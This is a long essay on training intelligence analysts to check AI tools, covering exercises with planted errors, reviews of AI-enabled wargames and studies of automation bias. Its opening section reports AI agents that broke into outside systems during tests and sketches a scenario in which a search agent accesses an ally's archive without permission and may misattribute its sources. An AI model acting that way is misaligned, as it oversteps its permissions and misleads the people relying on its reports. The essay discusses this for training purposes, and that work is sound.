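Designers can now base an AI system's misconduct on real incidents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond their instructions during tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. A designer can reuse the general pattern of these incidents and leave out the break-in technique, since players need to deal with the consequences and gain nothing from learning how an agent got in.

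In a version for analysts, an office gives an agent permission to search one archive. The agent also opens an ally's archive, and the office learns of this only when the ally complains. By then, an assessment that uses the agent's findings is on its way to a minister. The team has to decide whether to stop the agent, which would also stop three other urgent searches, and whether to recall the assessment. It must also find out which sentences in the assessment rely on the ally's material. Useful injects include a log that covers only part of the period and a finding from the ally's archive that turns out to be true and important.

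An agent can exceed its instructions without deceiving anyone. If it listed the ally's archive among its sources, the office has a permissions problem and a reader who overlooked the list. The agent misled its user if it attributed the material to the permitted archive. The designer should decide which happened and put it on the fact sheet, because players will ask. The disclosed break-ins make the plot believable, but they occurred in tests of hacking skill, so they don't show how often an office's search agent would behave this way.

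### Whose assumptions the players learn

A designer who scripts a deceptive AI decides when it lies, why, and what gives it away. Players may then mistake the designer's guesses for facts about AI. Intelligence Rising has this problem because Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and then reported that companies raced ahead in most games. They may be right that companies would do the same in the real world, but the game is poor evidence for that. They acknowledge that the facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the study, push its stories in particular directions. A commenter on *Wargaming AGI Development* doubts the value of wargaming AI because the subject is so speculative, but suggests that running many different scenarios might help.

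More scenarios help, but if one person writes them all, they will share that person's blind spots. Choosing the version at random has the same limit. Documented incidents constrain the plot better, but they leave out deceptions that nobody detected, so a course that relies on them may prepare analysts mainly for clumsy deceptions.

Players can challenge the designer's assumptions in the debrief, but only if some players disagree with them. Intelligence Rising recruited groups largely by word of mouth, and many of its players came from circles already interested in AI risk. A school could ask an engineer who finds the scenario far-fetched to review the script beforehand and speak in the debrief.

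Participants can also invent the deception themselves. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* announces a role-playing game in which the players act as the AI. In its starter scenario, they are a game-playing system in an unfamiliar game that awards points for expressions of human happiness. An instructor could give analysts ten minutes to write the search report that would earn the best rating for the least work, then have them swap reports and look for the gaps. They would probably think of tricks the designer had missed, and they would learn which of their usual checks are easy to satisfy.

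How much the objection matters depends on the lesson. "Compare a claim of a complete search with the access log" remains good advice even if the designer is wrong about why assistants mislead people, because the same check also catches counting errors. But "AI assistants hide unfinished work" is a claim about the world, and a scripted exercise is not evidence for it. In the debrief, the moderator should therefore explain that the assistant's deception was one of three equally likely outcomes in a random draw, and that the designer chose those odds for teaching.

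## Using a working AI tool to expose overreliance

In the port-closure exercise, a person or a script plays the assistant. If players get a working AI tool and a real task instead, an observer can see how much they rely on it. Several military and intelligence organisations have run such games since 2025. They mostly wanted to know what language models could add to planning and analysis, and none reports planting an error to see who would catch it.

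### The Snow Globe game of April 2025

The CIA and IQT held their game on Snow Globe, IQT's software for playing open-ended wargames with language models. Six people worked out a response to a crisis among countries with invented names, consulting one another and their AI assistants. The assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers had first tried a much smaller model, but players treated it as a search engine and some became frustrated.

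Before play, each person chose an assistant with one of six personas, written descriptions that steer a model's advice. The Pacifist prefers the least aggressive action and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The Tactician concentrates on immediate problems, the Strategist on long-term outcomes, Detail Oriented on specific plans, and Big Picture on overall goals. Personas can strongly affect how a game turns out. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) simulated a crisis between two invented countries with AI playing both leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs when both leaders had peaceful personas, and in 14 of 20 when both had warlike ones. An analyst who picks the Aggressor and then finds the case for force persuasive has partly chosen that advice herself. An instructor could demonstrate this by giving two players the same question and different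 personas.

Everyone who answered the survey after the game agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said it had helped them or their team achieve their goals, and half said it could handle ambiguous requests. Respondents rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Brennan and colleagues do not give the number of respondents in their article on the game, but these figures fit four people and not six. Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, and six whole-number ratings cannot average 4.25, while four ratings adding up to 17 would. "All respondents" may therefore mean four people, though this is an inference.

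"Seemed accurate" is also an impression. The article reports no comparison of the assistants' answers with the facts, so we can't tell whether the players' confidence was justified. The chat logs are better evidence of how people behaved. Only one player asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning, and that player had far more experience writing prompts than the others. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that better digital skills will change how officers use AI, which is plausible but rests on one person. The other five may also have checked facts elsewhere without mentioning it in the chat.

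They may have had little to check, because a language model's tendency to invent plausible details is useful in this kind of game. Brennan and colleagues call it "actually a benefit", since the assistant has to fill in a made-up world from a little background. Hogan and Brennen argue that a model that never invented anything would create more problems than it solved.

They have a good case when the model plays a foreign leader or narrates events, but invention undermines a lesson about checking the model's claims. If the assistant says an invented country has 40 days' supply of grain and the scenario never mentions grain, the statement is neither true nor false, and a player who asks for its source only slows the game down. After an hour, players have practised accepting unsourced details. The assistants in the April game also mixed real-world facts into the fiction, so a false claim about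 a real treaty would have looked much like a legitimate invention.

A game set in an invented country can still teach players to check the assistant's claims if a file of documents is the only source of facts about that country. The assistant may speculate about what the country will do, but anything it reports as fact must come from the file. IQT and the CIA plan to add declassified data and synthetic intelligence reports to later games, which would give their players sources to check against.

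### The officers who overruled a model

Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that officers at the college checked a language model's rulings during a wargame. On 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 used the model to adjudicate a campaign against a major adversary in the Indo-Pacific. They entered each unit's task, purpose and location in a spreadsheet. The model returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words covering losses, supplies and new positions, and the officers reviewed it before starting the next turn.

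The two groups completed nine turns between them in less than three hours, an average of four and a half each, while no team playing without AI completed more than two. The article also claims that the nine turns amount to 900, because the model simulated each one hundreds of times. Repeating a turn with different luck shows a range of results, but it does not give officers 900 decisions to practise.

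The officers had two hours of training beforehand in writing prompts and overriding the model. They also had tables of missile effectiveness, which they used to correct overly optimistic loss estimates. They made enemy missile salvos deadlier where the model had underestimated them, and stopped supply units from moving without orders. Trained people who have reference data will therefore overrule a model at least some of the time.

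Nobody counted the errors that the officers missed, so the ten corrections could be most of the model's mistakes or only a small share of them. Each review took only 60 to 90 seconds. If that included reading the ruling, the officers read at least 530 words a minute, roughly twice the usual speed. They may have divided up the text or read it beforehand, but a review that short is better suited to spot-checking a few numbers than to searching for any kind of error.

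An instructor could estimate the missed errors by having a second person check the same rulings independently. Suppose the officers catch 12 errors and the checker finds 15, with 9 on both lists. The officers caught 9 of the checker's 15, or 60%. If the 12 they caught are about 60% of all the errors, the total is about 20, and the officers missed about 8. The true total is probably higher, because the officers and the checker will both tend to miss the subtlest errors.

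On the sixth turn, the model reported a fuel shortage that the supply planners had overlooked at a staging base. The article presents this as a success but does not describe anyone confirming the shortage. A helpful warning needs the same check as a doubtful loss estimate, but may be less likely to get one because nobody has a reason to dislike it.

Two instructors and four students at the college wrote the article, and at least three of the students were in the groups that played. They want AI to become the default in all the college's planning exercises. They report that the AI groups identified 40% more risks and alternative developments than the other groups, but do not explain how anyone counted these or whether the extra ones were sound.

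### Errors in the Army War College and George Mason games

Students at the US Army War College were less exposed to a language model's mistakes. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield describe the college's game, Pacific Strategy, in a September 2025 article in War Room, the college's online journal. Over three days, student teams played through a six-month crisis in which China invaded Taiwan and the United States responded. After each turn, instructors discussed the main results and gave both teams' plans to the model, which recommended an outcome and drafted the next intelligence report. In large battles, the instructors decided who won and the model estimated each unit's losses. The model occasionally invented things, and the instructors edited its reports before the students saw them.

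Having instructors correct the model's drafts is sensible in a course on planning campaigns, but it means only the instructors practice catching errors. A school that runs such games could save the unedited drafts and use them in a separate class on checking, with the instructors' corrections as the answer key. Students could not dismiss the errors as contrived, since a model made them in ordinary use.

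In George Mason University's November 2025 game, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. The organisers designed the game to test the model and expressly not to train the attachés. A gamemaster screened the AI's moves only for obvious errors and factual impossibilities, and some errors reached the players. NSI published its report on the game in June 2026.

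He or she missed at least two errors. The AI justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around a Russian drilling platform by citing SOLAS, a 1974 convention on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out during play that SOLAS does not provide for such zones. The AI also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, although Russia does not export any to Poland. NSI does not report that any player noticed the second error.

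An AI adversary is poorly suited to teaching players to check a tool, because they can mistake the model's errors for the adversary's lies. A government might well cite a treaty that does not support its claim. NSI even counts the AI's made-up legal framework as an effective move, since the allies had to debate how to answer it. A player can reasonably dismiss the claim as a Russian bluff without learning anything about the software. Designers who want to expose overreliance should put the errors in an assistant that is supposed to help the players.

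### Do players accept a model's rulings?

Advocates of AI in wargames point to its speed and say people remain in charge. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, says the service's WarMatrix system keeps human judgement central to planning and adjudication and makes the analysis auditable.

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the Naval War College's wargaming department, doubt that players will use that freedom. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, they compare human and machine rulings on whether an aircraft carrier survives a missile attack. Players can challenge a human umpire, who can explain the ruling and change it. But the three argue that people often accept a model's ruling without question because its precise numbers look scientific. They also fear that commanders will learn to beat the model's version of the enemy. The George Mason game illustrates this risk, since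 the experts on Russia who reviewed it found the AI more measured than the Kremlin. For example, it never made a nuclear threat.

Compton and colleagues would still run software simulations before a game to give umpires tables of likely results, and use AI afterwards to sort through notes. But they offer no experiment to support their claim about acceptance, and the published games do not settle it. The officers at the Command and General Staff College challenged the model repeatedly, but they had training, tables and instructions to check it. The Snow Globe players mostly did not ask for sources, but sources hardly mattered in that setting.

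*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) provides better evidence that a model's rulings deserve questioning. AI judges ruled twice on the same 378 player actions, with the dice rolls kept fixed. When a judge could only adjust a difficulty taken from a rulebook, between 3% and 6% of outcomes changed the second time. When it set the difficulty freely, between 14% and 16% changed, so a player who asked again would have got the opposite result about one time in seven. The paper has not been peer reviewed, the study involved no human players, and Epstein is affiliated with the project that makes the exercise software. The study also measures only consistency, and a judge can be wrong in the same way twice. Still, it supports the Command and General Staff College's decision to tie its model to tables.

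In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, RAND researchers Worman and Rooney consider AI safer to use where organisers can cross-check its results. They also warn that a game with AI players may reveal more about how people interact with machines than about the problem it was meant to explore. That is a drawback in a game about Taiwan, but a class on overreliance is meant to examine that interaction. Designers can make cross-checking possible by planting errors for which they already know the correct answers.

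### Choosing which errors to plant

No published exercise for intelligence analysts appears to have hidden known errors in a working AI tool, logged who checked what, and disclosed the errors afterwards. The exercise proposed here therefore combines methods from experiments and classes.

The closest published example comes from a school. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a hidden mode that rewrote a chatbot's replies into fluent but wrong ones. Students had configured the chatbot themselves, and the false replies stopped once another model no longer rated any aspect of their configuration as poor. An exercise for analysts should not make errors depend on the quality of their instructions in this way, because they could conclude that a well-written request guarantees a true answer.

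In the proposed exercise, each analyst has 75 minutes to assess whether an invented country is about to mobilise its army. She has a file of 30 documents and an assistant that answers 20 set requests, such as "Which units have left their barracks?", in a fixed order. Every answer cites a document, but two of the answers are wrong. The designer generates all 20 answers with a language model, checks them against the file, edits in the two errors and saves the text so that every analyst sees the same answers. If an analyst asks for a source, the assistant shows the cited passage in full and unaltered.

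The type of error determines which check can reveal it.

| Type of error | Example | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The answer cites document 34, but the file has only 30 | Looking for the document |
| Distorted source | Document 12 says reservists "may be called up", but the answer says they have been | Reading the cited passage |
| Omission | The answer names two of the three units that moved | Searching the rest of the file |
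| Faulty reasoning | The answer treats two reports from one informant as independent | Comparing where the reports came from |

Invented sources are the easiest to catch. In the law classes described in VAILL's *Before You Trust the Output*, students spotted citations to nonexistent sources but missed real cases quoted misleadingly. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) also found that students mostly report errors they can easily verify, and suggests that they miss flawed reasoning because detecting it takes expertise. A distorted source works best as the first planted error, since any analyst who opens the document can see the distortion. An omission suits the second because analysts cannot find it by reading the cited document. Faulty reasoning is better left for a later class, since missing it may only show that the analyst lacks expertise.

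A planted error should be clear to anyone who checks the answer but should not stand out to someone who only reads it. The designer can test this on six colleagues who will not take part in the exercise. Three see only the answers and mark any that look odd. If they mark the planted error, it is too obvious. The other three also get the documents and are told to check the answer containing the error, which is too obscure if they miss it. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), an experiment with 560 participants, used correct answers, minor errors and major errors, and varied their order between people. A school that runs the exercise several times could also grade its errors as minor or major and learn which ones its analysts overlook.

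The error must also matter to the assessment. Checking all 20 answers at two minutes each would take 40 minutes, so a sensible analyst checks the ones her assessment depends on. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes less checking as a logical response to a reliable tool, so someone who leaves a trivial claim unchecked has not necessarily relied on the tool too much. But a call-up of reservists is central to the question of mobilisation, and an analyst who reports it without opening document 12 does not have that excuse. Several correct answers should be just as important, or players could learn to assume that important claims are false.

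The same method works in a game with an AI adjudicator. Suppose a table gives each missile a 38% chance of destroying its target. Twenty missiles fired at separate targets should destroy about eight on average. The designer could plant a ruling that gives the average as three. The error should be in the stated average rather than the number of hits, because three hits could also be bad luck.

### How many errors, and when the first should come

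Every planted error makes the tool less reliable, which changes the behaviour under study. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people are more likely to monitor a system poorly when it is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. An assistant that is wrong half the time will make most people careful, so it will reveal little about how they use a reliable one.

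People may adjust less than they should, however. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, a drop of 6 cents. A risk-neutral person who expected the same success rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20. But participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so they had reason to expect less success than in the demonstration.

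The same experiment found no significant difference between the effects of errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones. If analysts react similarly, a designer can plant an error in a simple factual answer, which is quick to check, without destroying trust in the assistant.

Two errors in 20 answers keep the assistant 90% accurate. Two errors are too few to grade an individual, but a class of 20 provides 40 chances to catch one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used a much higher rate, with one error in each of three of its five tasks. A higher rate gives more data on each person but also gives people more reason to become suspicious.

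The first error should come late, because early impressions of a tool tend to last. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), 21 of 28 experienced participants who saw correct output first said their trust began high and later fell. Of the 27 who saw errors first, only 8 reported even a slight rise in trust, and 11 said they did not trust the system at all. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a research survey, reports that people who see a system's strengths early are more prone to automation bias and make significantly more errors. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, cite a similar result from a task about kitchen rules. This may be the same experiment, so the two should not count as independent confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*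 also concludes that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour.

In the proposed exercise, the first ten answers are correct and the errors come at numbers 11 and 17. None of this research identifies ten as the right number, but it leaves time for trust to build and for a second error to follow. The test is also fair because such a run is plausible. A tool that is right 90% of the time will give ten correct answers in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

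Anyone who catches the error at number 11 is already on guard for the one at number 17, so the instructor should report the second result separately for analysts who caught the first error and those who missed it. Analysts should work at separate screens and report problems by private message so they don't alert the others.

An instructor worried about algorithm aversion can reverse the order. The assistant makes an obvious mistake in its second answer, then gives 18 sound ones, and the instructor counts how many of those sound answers participants refuse to use.

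### The answer key and the log

For each of the 20 answers, the answer key should give the correct statement, the document and paragraph that support it, and any change the designer made. It should also define what counts as catching an error. For the call-up of reservists, an analyst might report the problem, correct the claim in her assessment, or write that the call-up is only possible. Checking the 18 supposedly correct answers is as important as describing the two errors, because a language model may have added mistakes of its own. A light check like NSI's is not enough, because an analyst who spots an error it missed would appear to have raised a false alarm.

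The software should record which documents each analyst opened and when, what she searched for, and what she reported. An observer then compares this record with the written assessment. Asking participants afterwards whether they checked the AI's output is a poor substitute for this record. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States. Many said they check AI output, but the survey could not establish how often they do.

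| Did she open document 12? | Is the false claim in her assessment? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | She relied on the assistant |
| Yes | Yes | She checked but overlooked the difference, or trusted the assistant's reading over her own |
| Yes | No | She caught the error, if she reported or corrected it |
| No | No | She left the claim out for another reason, or doubted it without checking |

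The first two rows call for different lessons. Someone who never opened the document needs a reason to check, while someone who opened it and missed the difference needs practice comparing a claim with its source. An instructor who counted only the final mistakes would teach both the same lesson.

The log also needs to cover correct answers. Suppose one analyst flags both errors but also nine of the 18 correct answers, while another flags only one error. The first analyst caught more errors but made nine wrong judgements, compared with one for the second. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a quiz experiment that separately measured how well people could tell false answers from true ones and how readily they called any answer false. With only two errors per person, an instructor can report the number caught beside the number of false alarms.

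### Telling participants what was false

The instructor should disclose the errors only after everyone has handed in an assessment. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants got immediate feedback on their performance, and their trust in the automation fell whether its reliability was rising or falling. Telling analysts how they did on answer 11 would also put them on guard for answer 17.

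When disclosing the assistant's mistakes, the instructor should show each false answer beside the passage it distorted or the document it left out, along with the number of people who missed it. Parakh and Feigh had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Each result came from a series of decisions, so players struggled to tell which decision was to blame. After a bad result, they tended to delay their attacks, although the timing of their defence mattered more. Analysts who hear only that the assistant made two mistakes could likewise blame the wrong answers and distrust the sound ones.

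Everyone, including anyone who left early, should also get a corrected set of the 20 answers, and the instructor should announce any unplanned errors that were found. The instructor need only briefly remind the group that the designer chose the error rate. In *Spot The Error Activity*, Moghaddam (2025) has students look for faults in an unedited AI answer on their own before they discuss it in groups. The same order works here if the group gets the log for answer 11 without names. The group can then discuss why people did or did not open document 12, and which of the 18 correct answers they could reasonably have used without checking.

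## What is known about learning

An instructor who plants two errors in an AI assistant's answers can count how many people catch them during an afternoon exercise. That count doesn't show whether the same people will open the cited document three months later, when a real report is due and nobody has told them to expect a test.

### Four levels of evidence

People who evaluate training often sort their evidence into four levels, which the researcher Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in the 1950s. Reaction is what participants think of a session, including whether they believe they learned from it. Knowledge is what they can show on a test. Behaviour is what they do afterwards in their work, without a reminder. Results are what their organisation gains, such as having to withdraw fewer reports.

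Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. An analyst might enjoy the face-matching exercise but be unable to explain why a photograph taken from the side weakens a match. She might explain it correctly on a test but never check an original photograph afterward. Even if she does check, her agency may make as many mistakes as before because an editor cuts her caveats.

The level describes what was measured, but not whether the exercise caused the result. A class that scores well on a test may have known the answers before the exercise. To attribute the score to the exercise, an evaluator needs a test beforehand or a similar group that did not take part, and preferably both.

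The table places the exercises described so far by what their organisers or players have published about participants.

| Exercise | Published evidence about participants | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Incident Response | Two students' reflections | Reaction |
| HAIWIRE | None found | None |
| CISA's two exercises | The agency's view of what it gained itself | None |
| AI expansion of Backdoors & Breaches | An exit survey whose results do not appear to be public | Reaction at most |
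| NATO experiment with deepfakes | A vendor's account of planners' decisions | None (describes play) |
| ISIS Malaysia's exercise | Organisers' observations | None (describes play) |
| Intelligence Rising | Facilitators' lessons; surveys of players, with no results found | Unknown |
| AI Futures exercise | The organisers' opinion and one player's essay | Reaction |
| RAND's and the Institute for Security and Technology's crisis simulations | Findings about policy | None |
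| Snow Globe, April 2025 | A satisfaction survey and chat logs | Reaction |
| Command and General Staff College | Players' and instructors' account, with counts of turns and corrections | Reaction |
| Army War College's Pacific Strategy | Instructors' account | None (describes play) |
| George Mason University's Arctic game | Findings about the AI | None |
| Marine Corps card game on the Cold War | A test after play and preliminary data | Knowledge, weakly |

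Many of these organisers were not trying to teach, so an empty row is not a criticism of them. The card game is the only one with a claimed effect beyond participants' reactions, and it is about the Cold War. Combe writes that preliminary data suggest his team designed a useful teaching game, but the mismatch between the game and its test weakens that claim.

Records of play alone don't show whether an exercise changed how people behave at work. The officers at the Command and General Staff College corrected a language model ten times, which shows that they could do it that day. Nobody measured how often they did so before the course or later at their desks.

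Intelligence Rising may eventually provide better evidence of what players learn. CSER says it evaluates the game through surveys of participants before and after play, observation during the game and facilitators' assessments, and it promised academic publications based on them. The study of 43 games by Gruetzemacher and colleagues reports facilitators' conclusions about AI races, not what players learned, and no separate evaluation of the players appears to be public.

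Two projects outside intelligence work come a little closer. *Transformational Games* describes Secret Agent, in which each player adds two words to a prompt for an image generator. One player secretly tries to make the picture more biased, and the group studies the words and votes on who it was. The project gave players questionnaires before and after the game and reports that their attitudes shifted, but this does not show that they can spot a biased picture. RAi UK, a British programme on responsible AI, adapted a large role-play for collecting data and ran it in the UK and Australia. Its scenarios include misinformation and how far to trust AI recommendations, so it is worth following, but it does not seem to have published any measurements of learning.

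None of the analyst exercises in the table has a published before-and-after test or a comparison group. The best available evidence therefore comes from other kinds of training, and its value depends on how closely that training resembles an analyst's work with an AI tool.

### What teaching wargames have shown

In *Wargaming Preferences*, Rosen and Kerr (2024) studied War at Sea, a naval campaign game played at the US Naval War College. Between 2021 and 2023, instructors of 17 seminars could choose whether to add the game to their lessons, and about half did. In an earlier article, Rosen and Kerr compared students' answers to test questions on the Battle of Leyte Gulf. Students who had played the game showed a statistically significant gain in knowledge over those who had not. *Wargaming Preferences* does not give the size of the gain.

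That is evidence at the second level, with a comparison group of military officers. But the game added two seminars, or six hours, to the usual case study, and students who spend six more hours on a battle should know more about it with or without a game. The instructors who volunteered may also have been more enthusiastic teachers. The researchers could not repeat the comparison because the college then made a wargame compulsory in the course.

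Most of the follow-up covers students' reactions. Among the 35 students who played the game, the share who ranked activities like wargames among their three preferred ways to learn rose from 40% before the course to 77% afterwards. The share barely changed among students who didn't play. On a five-point scale, players gave 4.6 for enjoyment, 4.4 for better understanding of course concepts, and 3.8 to the statement that they had already seen or discussed ways the experience would affect their working lives.

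Students are not reliable judges of what taught them. Rosen and Kerr cite a Harvard physics class in which students thought they had learned less from active exercises, although tests showed that they had learned more. Their own players ranked the debrief in War at Sea as less useful than playing or preparing. Rosen and Kerr leave open whether the players were wrong or scholars overrate debriefs for experienced officers. Debriefs have produced gains in other kinds of training, so ranking last in a satisfaction survey isn't a good enough reason to cut one.

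Games may also help people remember. Rosen and Kerr report that in a 2019 experiment by Adam Wunische, students learned from both a lecture and a simulation, but only those in the simulation retained what they had learned. In an undergraduate politics course, the teacher taught four topics in different ways and gave a surprise quiz three months after a simulated air crisis. Students did best on the topic taught with a simulation and a debrief, and almost as well on the one taught with a simulation alone. They did worse on the two topics taught without a simulation, one through discussion alone and the other through discussion and a ten-page essay. Since each method covered a different topic, easier questions could explain part of the difference.

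The findings of these studies also apply to facts about AI tools. A class that plays through the FakeFinder case will probably remember for longer that a detector can have different error rates for different groups. But an analyst who fails to check a tool's output usually knows already that tools make mistakes and lacks the habit of checking. A quiz about Leyte Gulf doesn't measure habits.

Evidence from other fields that use exercises does not fill the gap. Vykopal and colleagues found that papers on cybersecurity exercises seldom address how to assess participants. Health care has far more evidence, with pooled results from more than 35,000 people showing that simulation improves knowledge, skills and behaviour. But most of this simulation is practice at a clinical task, such as giving an injection on a model arm, which takes much the same movements as injecting a patient. Discussing whether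 to suspend a detector does not give a team similar practice at checking a video.

### Games built for intelligence analysts

The best evidence about analysts' errors of judgement comes from the Sirius programme, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA funded computer games designed to reduce six biases that it considered important in all types of intelligence analysis. None of the games is about AI, but some of the biases resemble mistakes that people make with AI tools.

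Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two of the games, comparing each with a 30-minute training video on the same three biases as that game. In the first, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that invite biased thinking. The game targets confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes), the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character rather than their situation, and the belief that one is less biased than others. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and players see how biased their own decisions were and practise on new problems.

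One practice problem in the game involves testing a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Most people look for cases with both P and Q, but players learn that a case of P without Q is more informative, because a single one refutes the rule. For example, an analyst who believes that a certain general always moves his headquarters before an attack should look for times he attacked without moving it.

The researchers tested people before training, immediately afterwards, and again online, 8 weeks later for the first game and 12 weeks later for the second. The table shows how far average bias scores fell from the first test. In each experiment, about 240 people completed the laboratory session and more than 190 completed the online test.

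| Fall in bias scores | Game, at once | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, at once | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

Reductions in bias that last two or three months are impressive for a session of about an hour. The overall effect of the games was about 1.7 standard deviations at first and 1.1 at the follow-up. These figures come from comparing people with their own earlier scores, so they are not directly comparable to the 0.67 for debriefs, which comes from comparing different people. People also improved on kinds of confirmation bias that the first game had not covered.

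The results also show why knowledge and behaviour should be measured separately. In both experiments, people who had watched the video were better immediately afterwards at recognising biases and telling them apart. In the first, they scored 69 out of 100, against 59 for those who had played the game. But the players' own answers were less biased, so a test of recognition alone would have made the video look like the better training.

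Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the fall may come from practice with the tests, although the researchers used three versions and varied their order. The participants were people recruited in Pittsburgh, not analysts, and their average ages were about 25 and 28 in the two experiments. They knew they were being tested, and the same team had helped design both the games and the measures. An independent group checked the analysis, which makes calculation errors less likely but does not address these limits of the design.

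Anchoring is probably the closest of the six biases to overreliance on an AI tool. It means giving too much weight to the first piece of information, as an analyst might do if she saw a detector's score for a clip before watching it. An hour of the game reduced anchoring about as much as half an hour of video, and both effects lasted 12 weeks. The anchoring test was the least consistent of the measures, so it could have missed a small advantage for either.

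### An unannounced test of the first game

People may avoid a bias on a test because the test reminds them of it. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) removed the reminder in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Business students at HEC Paris signed up to play *Missing* on various dates. In a separate course with different teachers, they all had to solve a case about a racing team, and nobody told them it was connected to the game. Only some of them had played the game by then.

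In a teaching case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, students must decide whether to enter a race or withdraw. The potential rewards favour racing. One graph shows engine failures at different temperatures and seems inconclusive, while a second shows the races without failures, on a different scale. Students have to compare the two to see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold that morning.

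Of the 108 students who had not yet trained, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had trained. The researchers describe the trained students as 29% less likely to make this wrong choice, but these rates give a reduction of 19%. Training seems to have changed the decision of about one student in seven, and most trained students still chose to race. The counts are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 2 to 24 percentage points.

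Students picked their own training dates, so more careful people may have signed up earlier. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though that could be an effect of the game. The difference between trained and untrained students on the case remained after the researchers adjusted for that score, grades and work experience. It also held among students who played within a day before or after the case, although there were only 50 of them. Students who had played more than six weeks before the case did about as well as those who had played within 11 days of it.

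In their written reasons, trained students listed fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. They were also less confident in their decisions. Since the right answer was to withdraw, a general increase in caution would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence did not account for the effect, but this does not rule out caution, because a person can be both confident and cautious. A second case in which the bold choice was right would have been a better test of whether the training had only made students more cautious.

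This study is the strongest evidence that a single game can change what people do without a reminder. It comes close to measuring behaviour at work, but it covers only one decision, made in a course assignment. The training's design is its most useful lesson for exercises about AI. Students made biased choices, received feedback on each, and practised on several kinds of problem, for 80 to 100 minutes in all. In a moderated discussion, each player gets perhaps one decision, which is shared with the group.

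### Trainees who met automation failures

Other experiments test the idea behind planted errors directly, by letting some trainees experience a machine failure while others are only told that the machine can fail. In one, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

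The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, half of the students encountered two faults for which the aid gave no alarm, and the experimenter afterwards told them how many faults they had detected. The aid worked perfectly for the other half. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

Only 18% of the students who had experienced missed alarms overlooked this fault, compared with 80% of those who had received only the warning. With 23 students in the analysis, these percentages probably represent 2 people out of 11 and 8 out of 10. The experiment was tiny, but the very large difference suggests that a warning alone does little, so a course that only tells analysts to be careful may not help much.

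The advantage disappeared at the next missed alarm, which 18% of the first group and 22% of the second overlooked. By then, the students who had only heard the warning had experienced a failure themselves, and they learned about as much from it as the others had learned from the training. Exposure in class thus spared people one bad surprise, which matters a great deal if the first surprise at work could be a missed invasion. Analysts may not learn the lesson from work alone, because they may never find out what their software missed, whereas the students' readings would soon have made a missed fault obvious.

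The training did not, however, help students catch wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Experiencing missed alarms had made students watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses, which had always been right until then.

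An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, had the reverse result. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but paid no more attention when the aid was silent. In 2010, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students in *Misuse of automation*. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session, and all received one at the end. Two of the 44 students who had received the early wrong diagnosis followed the final one (4.5%), compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%).

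| Failure that people met first | What improved | What persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | Far fewer people overlooked the next missed alarm | 74% followed a wrong diagnosis |
| Wrong diagnoses (Manzey, Bahner and Hüper) | People checked diagnoses more thoroughly | They watched no more closely when no alarm was showing |
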